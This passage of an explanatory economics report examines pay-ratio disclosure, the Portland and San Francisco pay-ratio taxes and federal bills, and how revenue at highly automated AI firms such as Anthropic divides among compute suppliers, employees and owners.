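The ratio works best at a company like Gap, where the board hires a professional manager with no founding stake and the company directly employs most of the people who do its work. The directors chose to pay Dickson $17.2 million, and the ratio compares that with what a typical employee earns in a year. Where awards come every few years, as at Alphabet, several years' figures together give a fair idea of how generous the board is.

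The median is often more useful than the ratio itself. Before companies had to publish it, outsiders had no easy way to learn that half of Gap's employees earn $10,170 or less. Changes in the median are harder to interpret. Tesla's rose 37 percent, from $45,811 in 2023 to $62,786 in 2025. Tesla may have given its workers raises, or it may now employ fewer of its lowest-paid workers, and the pay figures alone aren't enough to tell which. Publishing the headcount and the total wage bill next to the median would make it much easier to tell.

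A defender of the rule can reply that the SEC designed it for judging executive pay, not for measuring income from ownership. Executive pay takes money from the other shareholders, but a dividend gives every shareholder the same amount per share, so Zuckerberg's dividend takes nothing from Meta's other shareholders. Companies also disclose founders' stakes in the same proxy statements as the ratio.

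This is a good answer to the complaint about founders as long as people use the ratio only for that purpose, but many don't. The AFL-CIO proposes requiring companies with a ratio above 100 to 1 to negotiate a union contract with their employees, according to HR Reporter, and San Francisco bases a business tax on a version of the ratio. Firm B, at 2 to 1, would count as a model employer under both and face neither the bargaining requirement nor the tax.

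The reply does less to address the problem of the changing workforce. The SEC meant the ratio to be used for judging one company's executive pay over time. In the first example, though, the ratio fell from 250 to 40 while the executive's pay stayed at $10 million. A shareholder could correct for this by looking at executive pay directly, but the ratio would then add no information.

At founder-controlled companies, the pay ratio is also of little use to other shareholders when they vote. Zuckerberg holds 60.8 percent of the votes at Meta, and Page and Brin together hold 52.7 percent at Alphabet, so the founders can decide the advisory vote on executive pay regardless of the ratio.

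## Have pay ratio disclosure and pay ratio taxes changed anything?

American companies published their first pay ratios in 2018, and some investors and boards reacted, but the national gap between executives and workers has not closed since. Portland and San Francisco tax companies whose ratios reach about 100 to 1. Both taxes raise money, but there is little sign that they have changed anyone's pay.

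### How investors, customers and boards reacted

Pan, Pikulina and colleagues (2022), in *Do Equity Markets Care about Income Inequality?*, found that companies with higher pay ratios had lower abnormal returns around the first announcements. Abnormal returns are the part of a share's price movement that the wider market doesn't explain. The reaction was stronger where shareholders were more averse to inequality. During 2018, inequality-averse investors also moved their money away from high-ratio companies more than other investors did.

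A high ratio might deter investors because they dislike inequality, or because they take low median pay as a sign of a business problem, such as trouble keeping staff. The shifts in shareholdings favor the first explanation, since a business problem ought to worry all investors. But if investors who dislike inequality react only to the published ratio, a company can win them back by automating its low-paid jobs.

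An earlier study of British firms suggests that selling shares in companies with high pay ratios may be a mistake. In *Within-Firm Pay Inequality* (2017), Mueller, Ouimet and Simintzi compared pay in top-level and bottom-level jobs and found that firms with wider gaps had higher valuations, stronger operating performance and larger share returns. They attribute this to better managers. The two findings can both be true, because a share price can fall on the day of an announcement even if the company does well for years, but the findings conflict on whether a large pay gap is bad news for shareholders.

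Customers seem to care about a firm's pay ratio when they are shown it. *Consumers Avoid Buying from Firms with Higher CEO-to-Worker Pay Ratios* (Mohan, Schlager and colleagues, 2018) found in experiments that a retailer with a high ratio had to halve its prices to make as good an impression as one with a low ratio. The effect on actual sales is probably much smaller, because shoppers rarely read the proxy statements that disclose these ratios.

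Chang, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Does Sensationalism Affect Executive Compensation?*, found that the total pay boards gave chief executives fell relative to a comparison group once disclosure began, and became less sensitive to the share price. Supporters of the ratio wanted lower pay, but the weaker link to the share price may be an unwelcome side effect, because shareholders usually want executives to gain or lose along with them.

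Pay can fall in relative terms while rising everywhere. The Economic Policy Institute's pay ratio was 408 to 1 in 2021, three years after disclosure began, and 325 to 1 in 2025. These figures mostly follow the stock market, so we can't tell from them what would have happened without disclosure, but any restraint from disclosure was too weak to offset the effect of rising share prices. Senator Bernie Sanders's office, in *The Tax Excessive CEO Pay Act* (2025), treats persistent large gaps as a reason to add a tax.

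### Portland's surtax

Portland, Oregon, was the first city to do so. In the City of Portland's *Ordinance No. 188129*, the council justified the tax with the economist Thomas Piketty's figures on rising American inequality. Only San Francisco has followed, according to the California Policy Center's *Does San Francisco Need Another Union-Backed Tax?*

Portland adds a pay ratio surtax to its existing business license tax, which is a tax on profits. The surtax raises a public company's license tax by 10 percent if its ratio is at least 100 to 1, and by 25 percent if it is at least 250 to 1. The City of Portland's *Pay Ratio Surtax* gives the example of a bank with a ratio of 1,000 to 1 that owes $250,000 in license tax and therefore pays a surtax of $62,500. The bank would have to cut its ratio by more than nine tenths to avoid the surtax completely, and no board is likely to do that to save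 $62,500.

The city expected the surtax to raise between $2.5 million and $3.5 million a year. Davis Polk's *Pay Ratio Rule Leads to Local Tax Increases* counted at least 545 public companies that paid the license tax, for a total of $17.9 million. NBC News' *Can a CEO tax strike a blow to inequality?* reports that the surtax brought in about $3.5 million for 2017, its first year, and that the city expected a similar amount for 2019. If the companies' license tax was still about $17.9 million, the surtax averaged nearly 20 percent of it, so most of that license tax must have come from companies with pay ratios of at least 250 to 1.

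The money would pay the salaries of about 60 first-year police officers. Samuel Brunson, a tax law professor quoted by NBC News, said such taxes raise little revenue and don't appear to affect executive pay or do much for other workers. The small sums make his point about pay plausible, although he offered it as a judgment, not a research finding.

Portland uses the ratio that each company reports to the SEC, so the city does not have to audit payrolls but does depend on federal rules. If the SEC adopts its May 2026 proposal, most public companies will have no reported ratio for Portland to use.

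### San Francisco's tax

San Francisco's Overpaid Executive Gross Receipts Tax is larger and also covers private companies. Voters approved it by 30 points in 2020, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in TaxProf Blog's *San Francisco Voters Reject Expanded “Overpaid CEO” Tax*, and it took effect in 2022. City officials had forecast that it would raise between $60 million and $140 million a year, the San Francisco Public Press reports. Collections reached as much as $140 million, according to the text of the 2026 measure in GrowSF's *Annotated Legal Text*.

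A company owes the tax if its highest-paid manager earns more than 100 times the median pay of its San Francisco employees. That manager need not be the chief executive, so a company led by a modestly paid founder, as DoorDash is, can still owe the tax if its president earns far more. The city also converts part-time pay to a full-time equivalent, which gives a company with many part-timers a higher median than it would have under the SEC's rule.

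San Francisco's pay ratio tax is a percentage of gross receipts (total revenue) in the city for most companies, and most of those with receipts of $5 million or less are exempt. In 2024, voters passed Proposition M, a compromise between unions and business groups that cut the pay ratio tax rates by 80 percent. The city raised its ordinary gross receipts tax to make up the money. Unions then proposed much higher pay ratio tax rates in Proposition D, which voters rejected in June 2026.

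| Pay ratio | Rate in 2022–2024 | Rate in 2025–2026 | Proposition D (rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100, up to 200 | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.183% |
| Over 200, up to 300 | 0.2% | 0.04% | 0.374% |
| Over 300, up to 400 | 0.3% | 0.06% | 0.556% |
| Over 400, up to 500 | 0.4% | 0.08% | 0.748% |
| Over 500, up to 600 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.930% |
| Over 600 | 0.6% | 0.12% | 1.121% |

Large companies that use more than half of their San Francisco payroll for their own administration and management, as a head office does, pay a percentage of that payroll instead of their receipts. That rate originally ran from 0.4 to 2.4 percent and now runs from 0.08 to 0.48 percent. Proposition D would have raised it to between 0.75 and 4.47 percent. Under the current schedule, the top rates will rise to 0.129 percent of receipts and 0.514 percent of payroll by 2028, according to the San Francisco Ballot Simplification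 Committee's *Increases to Business Tax Based on Comparison of Top Executive’s Pay* (2026).

Proposition D would also have used the median pay of all a company's employees, wherever they worked. Under the current rule, a retailer with only its head office in San Francisco can have a high median there, even if most of its employees work in low-paid shop jobs elsewhere. The proposed median would have raised more companies' pay ratios above 100 to 1 and moved others into higher brackets.

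The San Francisco Controller's Office's *Raising the Overpaid Executive Gross Receipts Tax / Reducing Business Taxes* (2026) overstates this effect. It estimates that wages in the city are 40 percent above the national average, and assumes that ratios would therefore rise by 67 percent. But if local pay is $140 and national pay is $100, switching to the national figure raises the ratio by 40 percent. A 67 percent rise would require national pay to be 40 percent below local pay, which would be $84 rather than $100.

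The mistake raises the estimated tax in the office's example of a technology company with $30 billion in revenue and a ratio of 350. The office puts the company's new ratio at 583 and its tax under Proposition D at $28.1 million. With a 40 percent rise, the ratio would be 490 and the tax about $22.6 million. Both tax amounts are far above the $1.8 million the company would owe at current rates. The office forecast that Proposition D would raise an extra $250 million to $300 million a year, and it is unclear whether that forecast contains the same error.

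### What triggers the tax and what it is charged on

San Francisco's tax is charged on a company's receipts, and the company's pay ratio determines whether it owes the tax and at what rate. Receipts remain a workable tax base when software replaces workers, but the pay ratio becomes unreliable.

Suppose that Firm A and Firm B, the invented companies with $1 billion in revenue each, have all their staff in San Francisco and make 2 percent of their sales there. Since 2024, the city has weighted most companies' local sales at 75 percent and the local share of their payroll at 25 percent. Each firm therefore has $15 million of San Francisco receipts based on its sales and $250 million based on its payroll.

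| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of workers | 5,000 | 20 |
| Pay ratio | 120 to 1 | About 2 to 1 |
| San Francisco receipts | $265m | $265m |
| Tax at current rates | $53,000 | None |
| Tax under Proposition D | $484,950 | None |

Firm B has as much revenue to tax as Firm A, even though its wage bill is one sixtieth the size. The formula uses the share of a company's payroll that is in the city, so twenty people count as much as 5,000 if they are the whole staff. Twenty people are also much easier to move. If Firm B relocated them to Oakland, its San Francisco receipts would fall from $265 million to $15 million.

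Partial automation can also shrink the receipts that the city taxes. The technology company in the Controller's example has 40 percent of its payroll in San Francisco. If it replaced half of that local payroll with software and kept all its workers elsewhere, the local share would fall to 25 percent. Its San Francisco receipts would drop from about $3.0 billion to $1.9 billion, even if its total sales stayed the same. They would not drop if the company automated evenly across all its offices.

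The payroll version of the tax is worse suited to automated companies, because a company that replaces its head office staff with software loses the high ratio and the payroll. Even if the city could apply Proposition D's top rate to Firm B's entire $10 million payroll, it would collect only $447,000.

In the earlier example, a company's pay ratio fell from 250 to 1 to 40 to 1 when it replaced 850 service workers. If it had $500 million in San Francisco receipts, its tax at Proposition D's rates would fall from $1.87 million to nothing. That tax saving is small next to the $34 million it saved on wages, so it would hardly be the reason for the layoffs, but it would add to the company's financial gain from them.

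The company could instead get down to 100 to 1 by raising its median pay to $100,000. It would have to give 401 service workers an extra $60,000 each, at a cost of about $24 million a year. No company would spend that much to avoid a $1.87 million tax. Cutting the chief executive's pay from $10 million to $4 million would also bring the ratio to 100 to 1, and would save $6 million a year. The board could already make that saving without the tax, so the tax would change its decision only if avoiding another $1.87 million was enough to persuade it.

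Companies close to 100 to 1 have a stronger incentive, because a small change in the ratio can remove the whole tax bill. The power company Pacific Gas and Electric reported median employee pay of $198,261 for 2025 and paid its chief executive $19.8 million, a ratio of 99.9 to 1. A raise of about $14,000 for the chief executive would have pushed the ratio above 100 to 1.

### The fight over Proposition D

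Supporters mostly argued that San Francisco needed the money. The city had a deficit of about $600 million and, according to the text of the measure, expected to lose more than $300 million a year because of federal health cuts. The union SEIU 1021 said the measure would raise over $200 million a year for hospitals, mental health programs and other services. Supporters also thought that companies with very large pay gaps could afford to contribute more.

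SEIU 1021 said only companies with at least 1,000 employees and more than $1 billion in revenue would pay the tax. The official summary of the measure mentions only the $5 million exemption for the version charged on receipts. If a 1,000-employee minimum applied, Firm B would be exempt whatever its pay ratio.

Opponents said the tax would drive employers away. The California Policy Center, which favors lower taxes, pointed to an office vacancy rate of 30.4 percent in early 2026 and to companies moving their headquarters. It also accused the unions of going back on the 2024 compromise and of asking for money that California's proposed billionaire tax was already meant to raise.

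Opponents of Proposition D got some support from the San Francisco Controller's Office, which used a model of the local economy to estimate that the measure would leave the city with 944 fewer jobs on average over 20 years and reduce its output by $206 million. The job loss is a fraction of 1 percent of the city's several hundred thousand jobs. In the model, business costs and city spending each rise by $275 million, and the private sector loses more jobs than the public sector gains. *Local news headlines get the economic impact of Prop. D totally wrong* (2026), from the local news site 48 Hills, objected to how newspapers presented the estimate.

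Mission Local notes that the true loss could be larger because the model doesn't fully capture how big companies might respond. The technology company with $30 billion in revenue could save $27.9 million of its $28.1 million bill by moving its whole payroll out of the city. A national retailer in another of the office's examples could save only 46 percent, because more of its San Francisco receipts come from local sales.

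Companies have moved work out of San Francisco, but the tax is probably not the main cause. In a group of companies, mostly from the information sector, the average share of payroll in the city fell from 44 percent in 2018 to 19 percent in 2021, before the tax took effect. The office lists remote work, a falling population and earlier tax increases among the likely reasons. The share fell to 11 percent by 2024 and stayed there in 2025, after the 80 percent cut in the tax. One year is too short to tell whether the cut helped stop the decline.

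Retailers accounted for 5 percent of the receipts that San Francisco taxed in 2024, but the office expected them to pay 27 percent of the tax under Proposition D. Retailers tend to have low median pay and low profit margins. At a rate of 0.748 percent, a retailer with a 3 percent profit margin would lose a quarter of its profit on local receipts, while Firm B, which has a 40 percent margin, would pay nothing.

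Gilman (2026) reported the defeat of Proposition D in *San Francisco’s ‘Overpaid CEO’ tax fails, big loss for city unions*, when the count was 54 to 46 percent against it. Opponents spent $5.8 million and supporters $2.7 million. Some of the opponents' money went to Proposition C, a rival measure that would have kept the low rates and exempted more small businesses. Voters also rejected Proposition C, by a wider margin.

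### Los Angeles and Congress

Unions in Los Angeles wanted a similar tax on the November 2026 ballot. It would apply to companies with pay ratios above 50 to 1, calculated using the median pay of their Los Angeles employees. According to The Nation (2026), the campaign expected the tax to raise more than $500 million a year for uses including affordable housing and after-school programs.

Los Angeles cleared two versions of a pay ratio tax for signature gathering in late 2025, one for employers with at least 300 employees and one for those with at least 1,000. Neither made the ballot, according to Los Angeles County's official list, *Measures Appearing on the Ballot* (2026), as revised in August. In May, SFV News Portal's *Nine Petitions for City of L.A. are Awaiting Updates* (2026) listed both petitions as unexpired but with no recent activity. The first expires in November 2027 and the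 second in December 2027, so a later vote is possible.

The first version would charge a company between one and ten times its regular city business tax, according to *New “Overpaid CEO Tax Ordinance” in Los Angeles would evade two-thirds vote* (2025) by the Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Association, which opposes the tax. Either its small number of employees or its low pay ratio would be enough to exempt Firm B from both versions.

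The main federal proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Tax Excessive CEO Pay Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Bernie Sanders and four other senators. It would add between 0.5 and 5 percentage points to the 21 percent corporate income tax rate, starting at pay ratios above 50 to 1 and reaching the maximum above 500 to 1. The bill uses the highest-paid employee's pay if that person isn't the chief executive, and it covers private corporations with average annual revenue of at least $100 million.

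Firm A, with a pay ratio of 120 to 1, would owe one extra percentage point on its $150 million profit, or $1.5 million. Firm B, with a ratio of 2 to 1, would owe nothing extra on its $400 million profit, although the full five points would come to $20 million. As with Portland's surtax, an automated company's low pay ratio would exempt it even if its profits were large.

The bill would average pay over five years, which smooths out occasional stock awards but keeps a single very large award in the figures for longer. Elon Musk's reported pay of $158.4 billion for 2025 would add up to an average of at least $31.7 billion a year, about 500,000 times Tesla's current median. Tesla would face the top rate for all five years, even if Musk never earned any of the shares he was awarded.

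The senators anticipated that companies might change their workforces to lower the ratio. Their bill would require the Treasury to write rules against such manipulation, "including by using the services of contractors rather than employees". The Treasury could try to apply them to a company that replaced its call center with software, but it would have trouble calling that manipulation if the software was cheaper than the staff. It would also have to decide how many of the departed workers to count in the ratio, and for how long.

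Congress Docket (2025), a tracking site, lists no action on the Senate bill since its referral to the Finance Committee on September 16, 2025. House members introduced the U.S. House version (2025) five days before the Senate's. Both bills are still pending, but they will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

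## Where does the income of a highly automated firm go?

Firm B, the invented company with twenty workers, pays 1 percent of its revenue in wages. Real companies that pay such a small share mostly earn their money from assets they own rather than from automated work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is one of the best-documented companies that sell work done by AI. In the first half of 2026, 19 percent of its revenue went to employees and about 55 percent went to compute suppliers.

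### Real companies with few workers

Tether, which issues a digital token worth one US dollar, reported about $13 billion in profit for 2024 with fewer than 200 employees. It invests the dollars customers give it and keeps the returns, so its profit per worker depends more on the size of its reserves than on automation. Property trusts and pipeline partnerships with no employees are also poor examples of highly automated firms, because a related company employs the people who run them.

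Small software companies that use AI to write their code work more like Firm B, but on a much smaller scale. Base44, which builds apps from written descriptions, had eight employees when the website company Wix bought it in 2025 for about $80 million. Software companies with few employees could be valuable well before AI wrote code. WhatsApp had 55 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it for $19 billion in 2014.

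Anthropic is much larger, with about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. Its revenue per employee over the previous twelve months was $6.6 million, up from $1.4 million a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*, gives estimates of $3.2 million for Meta and $2.5 million for Google. Anthropic's figure is well above Firm A's $200,000 per worker but still far below Firm B's $50 million.

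Accounting choices affect revenue per employee. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to Sacra, an investment research firm, Anthropic counts everything these customers pay as revenue and records the marketplace's cut as an expense. OpenAI counts only what it keeps from some similar sales. If a customer pays $100 and the marketplace keeps $20, Anthropic's method gives $100 of revenue and OpenAI's gives $80.

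The headcount also leaves out people who work for other firms. Cloud companies employ the technicians who run the data centers, and AI developers use contractors such as Mercor to find specialists who write and check training examples.

### A dollar of Anthropic's revenue

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for the tokens they use, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). The table shows where the company's revenue went in the first half of 2026, using revenue, pay and compute figures from EconoTimes and the operating loss from Nolan.

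| First half of 2026 | Amount | Per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | $8.9bn | 55 cents |
| Employees, including stock | $3.2bn | 19 cents |
| All other costs | $4.9bn | 30 cents |
| Operating loss | −$0.7bn | −4 cents |
| **Revenue** | **$16.3bn** | **100 cents** |

The other costs presumably include the marketplaces' cut, marketing, legal fees and charitable donations. Electricity and depreciation don't have their own lines because Anthropic has mostly rented its computers. It spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets in those six months (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). The computers' owners bear most of the cost of power and aging chips, and recover it through the rent.

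Anthropic's personnel costs are shrinking as a share of revenue even though its staff is growing. 杨 reports that these costs were more than twice the company's revenue in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 they were $1.7 billion, or 10 cents per dollar of revenue. About $1.1 billion of that was stock. The cost per employee is still high, at $106,920 per month according to Kabir (2026) in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*.

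Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company mainly blamed $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its long contracts, and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes both figures from the company's filing. Without the non-cash donation charge, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

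Anthropic also publishes an "adjusted" profit that excludes both stock pay and the donations. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the adjusted margin was 15 percent in the third quarter, down from 19 percent in the second. The adjusted figure helps show how much cash the business generates, but it leaves out the cost of stock pay, the largest part of employees' pay.

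Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, the most widely reported number, shows very little about where its revenue went. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) attributes $94 billion of the loss to an accounting adjustment. Anthropic had borrowed from investors using notes that convert into shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules made it record the increase as a loss, even though it had not paid that amount to anyone out of its revenue.

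### Employees who are also owners

The expense figures greatly understate what Anthropic's employees stand to receive from owning shares, because they use values from the day of the grant and Anthropic's value has since risen enormously. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) multiplies the number of shares covered by employees' options and stock units by the initial public offering price of $83. The result is 48 times the company's personnel costs for the first nine months of the year.

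The average is $43.9 million per employee, before taxes and the cost of exercising options, but Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, reports that at least 400 early hires will be worth $100 million or more. The distinction between workers and owners hardly matters for these people, but it still matters for the technicians and contractors who work for other companies, since they generally don't receive Anthropic stock.

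The losses also raise Anthropic's labor share. Its value added is roughly its personnel costs plus its operating result, ignoring depreciation. Workers received between 110 and 128 percent of it in the first half of 2026, depending on whether donations count as a cost, which means that investors covered part of the payroll. In the third quarter, with donations left out of costs, the share was about 54 percent, close to the national figure. Government statisticians would get lower shares because they count research spending as investment. Even so, a company can give its workers a small part of its revenue and still have an ordinary or very high labor share, as long as it pays most of its revenue to suppliers.

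### OpenAI's payments to Microsoft

OpenAI's accounts are harder to read because they sort costs by purpose. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron) gives figures from the company's audited statements, which the Financial Times verified. OpenAI had $13.1 billion of revenue in 2025 and $34 billion of costs, including $19.2 billion for research and development and $7.5 billion for delivering its services. Salaries are spread across all the cost lines, so these totals don't show what employees received. Stock pay was among the largest expenses in the first half of 2025, according to *OpenAI's First Half Results* (Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg).

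OpenAI's spending on one supplier, Microsoft, is much clearer. OpenAI recorded $17.2 billion of expenses to Microsoft, which was half its total costs and $1.32 for every dollar of revenue. Zitron believes the largest part, $10.6 billion, was mostly for training models. Investors covered the costs that revenue didn't, and some of that support came from Microsoft, which is both a shareholder and a supplier. ProPakistani's *OpenAI Suffered 8x More Losses in 2025* (2026) puts OpenAI's loss at about $8 billion excluding stock pay, Microsoft computing credits and other non-cash items, compared with an operating loss of $20.9 billion.

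### From the compute bill to the chip makers

A cloud company spends most of the compute rent it receives on equipment. Tully reports that chips and other gear make up around 80 percent of the cost of a data center. Suppose a data center has $8 billion of equipment that lasts five years and a $2 billion building that lasts twenty. The owner borrows half of the $10 billion total at 7 percent. The center uses 200 megawatts of power at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, employs 150 people and earns $2.5 billion a year in rent.

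| Use of the rent | Amount | Per dollar of rent |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation of equipment | $1,600m | 64 cents |
| Depreciation of the building | $100m | 4 cents |
| Interest | $350m | 14 cents |
| Electricity | $123m | 5 cents |
| Staff | $22m | 1 cent |
| Profit before tax | $305m | 12 cents |

These figures are invented, apart from the 80 percent, but they show how much profit depends on the life of a chip. If the equipment became obsolete after four years, yearly depreciation would rise by $400 million and the profit would become a loss of $95 million. Pay for the data center's staff would still be about 1 percent of the rent.

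Money spent on equipment goes to companies such as Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips. In the year to January 2026, Nvidia earned a net profit of $120.1 billion on revenue of $215.9 billion, or 56 cents of each dollar after tax. Making the products cost about 29 cents, much of which went to manufacturers in Asia. Nvidia doesn't publish its wage bill, but multiplying its roughly 42,000 employees by their median pay of $282,050 gives about $12 billion, or between 5 and 6 cents per dollar of revenue. Average pay is probably higher than the median because of large stock awards, but even if it were 50% higher, the wage bill would be only about 8 cents.

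Anthropic spent 55 cents of each customer dollar on compute in the first half of 2026. If the companies that rented it this compute resembled the hypothetical data center, about 35 of those cents paid for equipment. If Nvidia had supplied all the equipment, about 20 cents would have become Nvidia's profit and about 2 cents its employees' pay. That profit would slightly exceed what all of Anthropic's employees received.

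The real amount going to Nvidia is smaller, because Anthropic also uses chips that Amazon and Google designed for themselves, according to inter.capital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. Amazon and Google may keep some of the margin that Nvidia would have earned.

Suppliers have also protected themselves against a fall in demand. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within twelve months. Tully examined seven contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic cannot cancel 70 percent of them by value, so it must pay those suppliers even if its customers leave. A contract with SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month is more flexible because either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital.

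Anthropic now plans to buy some of its own chips and install them in data centers that others operate. The cost of those chips will then appear in its accounts as depreciation instead of rent. Because depreciation is part of gross value added and rent is not, Anthropic's labor share will tend to fall, even if its staff, their work and their pay stay the same.

### Who keeps the money saved on wages?

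The company that replaced 850 service workers with software cut its payroll by $34 million a year. If the software costs its supplier $4 million a year to run, that leaves $30 million for someone to gain.

If only one supplier has software that can do the job, it can charge almost $34 million and keep nearly all of the gain. If several suppliers offer equally good software, competition pushes the price down toward $4 million, and the company that laid off its workers keeps the $30 million. But its competitors can buy the same software and undercut its prices. The company then has to lower its own prices to keep its customers, who get most of the $30 million. A company with few competitors can keep the gain for much longer.

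The result changes if chips or electricity are scarce. Software suppliers then bid against each other for them, which raises the $4 million running cost, and part of the gain goes to whoever owns the chips, the power plant or the land with a grid connection. This part is economic rent, and the high price Anthropic pays for short-term compute probably includes some of it.

AI developers are already passing some money to customers as they compete on price. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Nolan. That is about 3.5 percent of the third quarter's revenue. Revenue still rose 47 percent because customers used the models much more.

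Economists disagree about whether the owners of hardware or the owners of AI models will gain more in the long run. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect hardware owners to gain more. They reason that software is easy to copy once it exists, but every copy needs a computer or a robot to run on. In one version of their model, the share of income that goes to physical capital is α(K/Y)^θ, where K is physical capital, including computers and robots, and Y is total output. The constant α sets how much physical capital matters in production, and θ is negative because thinking and machinery cannot easily replace each other.

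With α at 0.3 and θ at −1, for example, physical capital earns 30 percent of income when output equals K. If AI multiplies the supply of thinking by 3.5 while the stock of machines stays the same, output doubles and physical capital's share rises to 60 percent. As thinking becomes more plentiful, the share approaches 100 percent. Adding machines would slow this rise, so the conclusion depends on AI improving faster than people can build hardware.

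Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, instead expects the lasting gains to go to the owners of AI models. Anyone with enough money can build another robot, so competition keeps the return on robots near normal. But a leading AI model is protected intellectual property, so its owner can charge a markup. Wossnig sets this rent at about an eighth of national output in his main simulations, which he calls conservative. It reaches a quarter if the rent grows with automation. Because Wossnig assumes the size of the rent, the simulations show only what would follow if it existed.

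So far the accounts fit the hardware view better. Nvidia keeps more than half its revenue as profit, while OpenAI's operating loss in 2025 was 160 percent of its revenue. Anthropic's operating loss that year was more than $8 billion, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). But models could still earn rents. Developers are paying now to train models that they hope to sell later, and Growiec and colleagues themselves suspect that AI companies are keeping prices low to grow. Tully reports that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Further gains like this would leave much more for the owners of models.

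Where the income goes also depends on where the owners live. If a British insurer replaces its claims staff with an American model, it pays a fee to a company abroad instead of wages to people in Britain, though British customers could still gain from cheaper insurance. In Wossnig's simulations of a country that imports its AI, foreign owners use the income from it to buy local businesses and eventually hold about 70 percent of the country's capital.

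Profits in the United States go mostly to a small group. Growiec and colleagues cite estimates of the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). The estimates are 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for ownership of shares in public companies. Lower prices would spread the gains from automation more widely, at least for things most people buy.

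### What companies will have to report

American public companies will soon have to publish much more about their wage bills. In November 2024 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting rules, issued a standard called ASU 2024-03. It requires a public company to break down each main expense line in a note to its accounts, with separate amounts for employee pay (including stock and benefits), depreciation, inventory purchases and amortization of intangible assets such as patents.

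The standard applies to annual reports for financial years that begin after December 15, 2026, and to quarterly reports in years that begin after December 15, 2027. A company whose financial year is the calendar year will publish its first annual breakdown, covering 2027, in early 2028. Nvidia's first should also appear then, because its financial year starts only about a month later.

If OpenAI were a public company, readers could then see how much of its research spending went to employees. They could also estimate any company's value added by summing pay, depreciation, amortization and operating profit, and calculate its labor share. Few American companies now publish enough for this.

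The standard doesn't require a separate figure for rented compute, which would usually end up in a remainder that the company only has to describe in words. A company that replaced employees with rented AI would report lower pay and a larger remainder, but so would one that replaced them with a contractor. The standard also doesn't apply to private companies.

In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many jobs they had left unfilled because of it. Like the pay ratio bills, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Since March 2025 New York State has included a narrower question about automation on the form that employers file before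 mass layoffs.

Companies would have to judge for themselves whether AI caused a layoff, and many layoffs have several causes. A company might blame AI to impress investors, or blame weak sales to avoid bad publicity. Firm B could honestly report no AI layoffs, because it started with twenty people and never had a larger staff to lay off.

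## Does the labor share still show who earns the income?

The labor share still shows how income divides between workers and owners, and it remains much more useful than the pay ratio when firms automate. Firm A pays its workers $600 million out of $800 million in value added, so its labor share is 75 percent. Firm B pays $10 million out of $550 million, or 1.8 percent. Firm B's pay ratio of 2 to 1 gives no indication that its labor share is so low.

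Unlike the pay ratio, the national labor share also distinguishes automation from outsourcing. If a contractor hires the 850 service workers from the earlier example, their $34 million in wages moves to another payroll and the national wage total stays the same. If software replaces them and they find no other jobs, the total falls by $34 million.

A single firm's labor share is less reliable. If Firm A contracted out half its payroll, it would pay $300 million in wages out of $500 million in value added. Its labor share would fall to 60 percent even though the same people were doing the same work.

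### Two official American measures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' usual labor share figure covers only nonfarm businesses, so it leaves out government, nonprofits and households. Government makes no profit, so nearly all its value added is pay. But national accounts credit homeowners with rent on their own homes, and hardly any of that is pay.

A second measure, from Commerce Department data, is employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, which is all the income earned from production in the country. This share is lower because self-employed people's earnings are included in total income but not in employees' pay.

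| | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Commerce Department |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the economy | Nonfarm business | All of it |
| Whose pay counts | Employees and self-employed | Employees |
| Around 1980 | 62.4% (1980s average) | 58% (1980) |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 53.8% | 51.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | About 52.4% | 49.6% |

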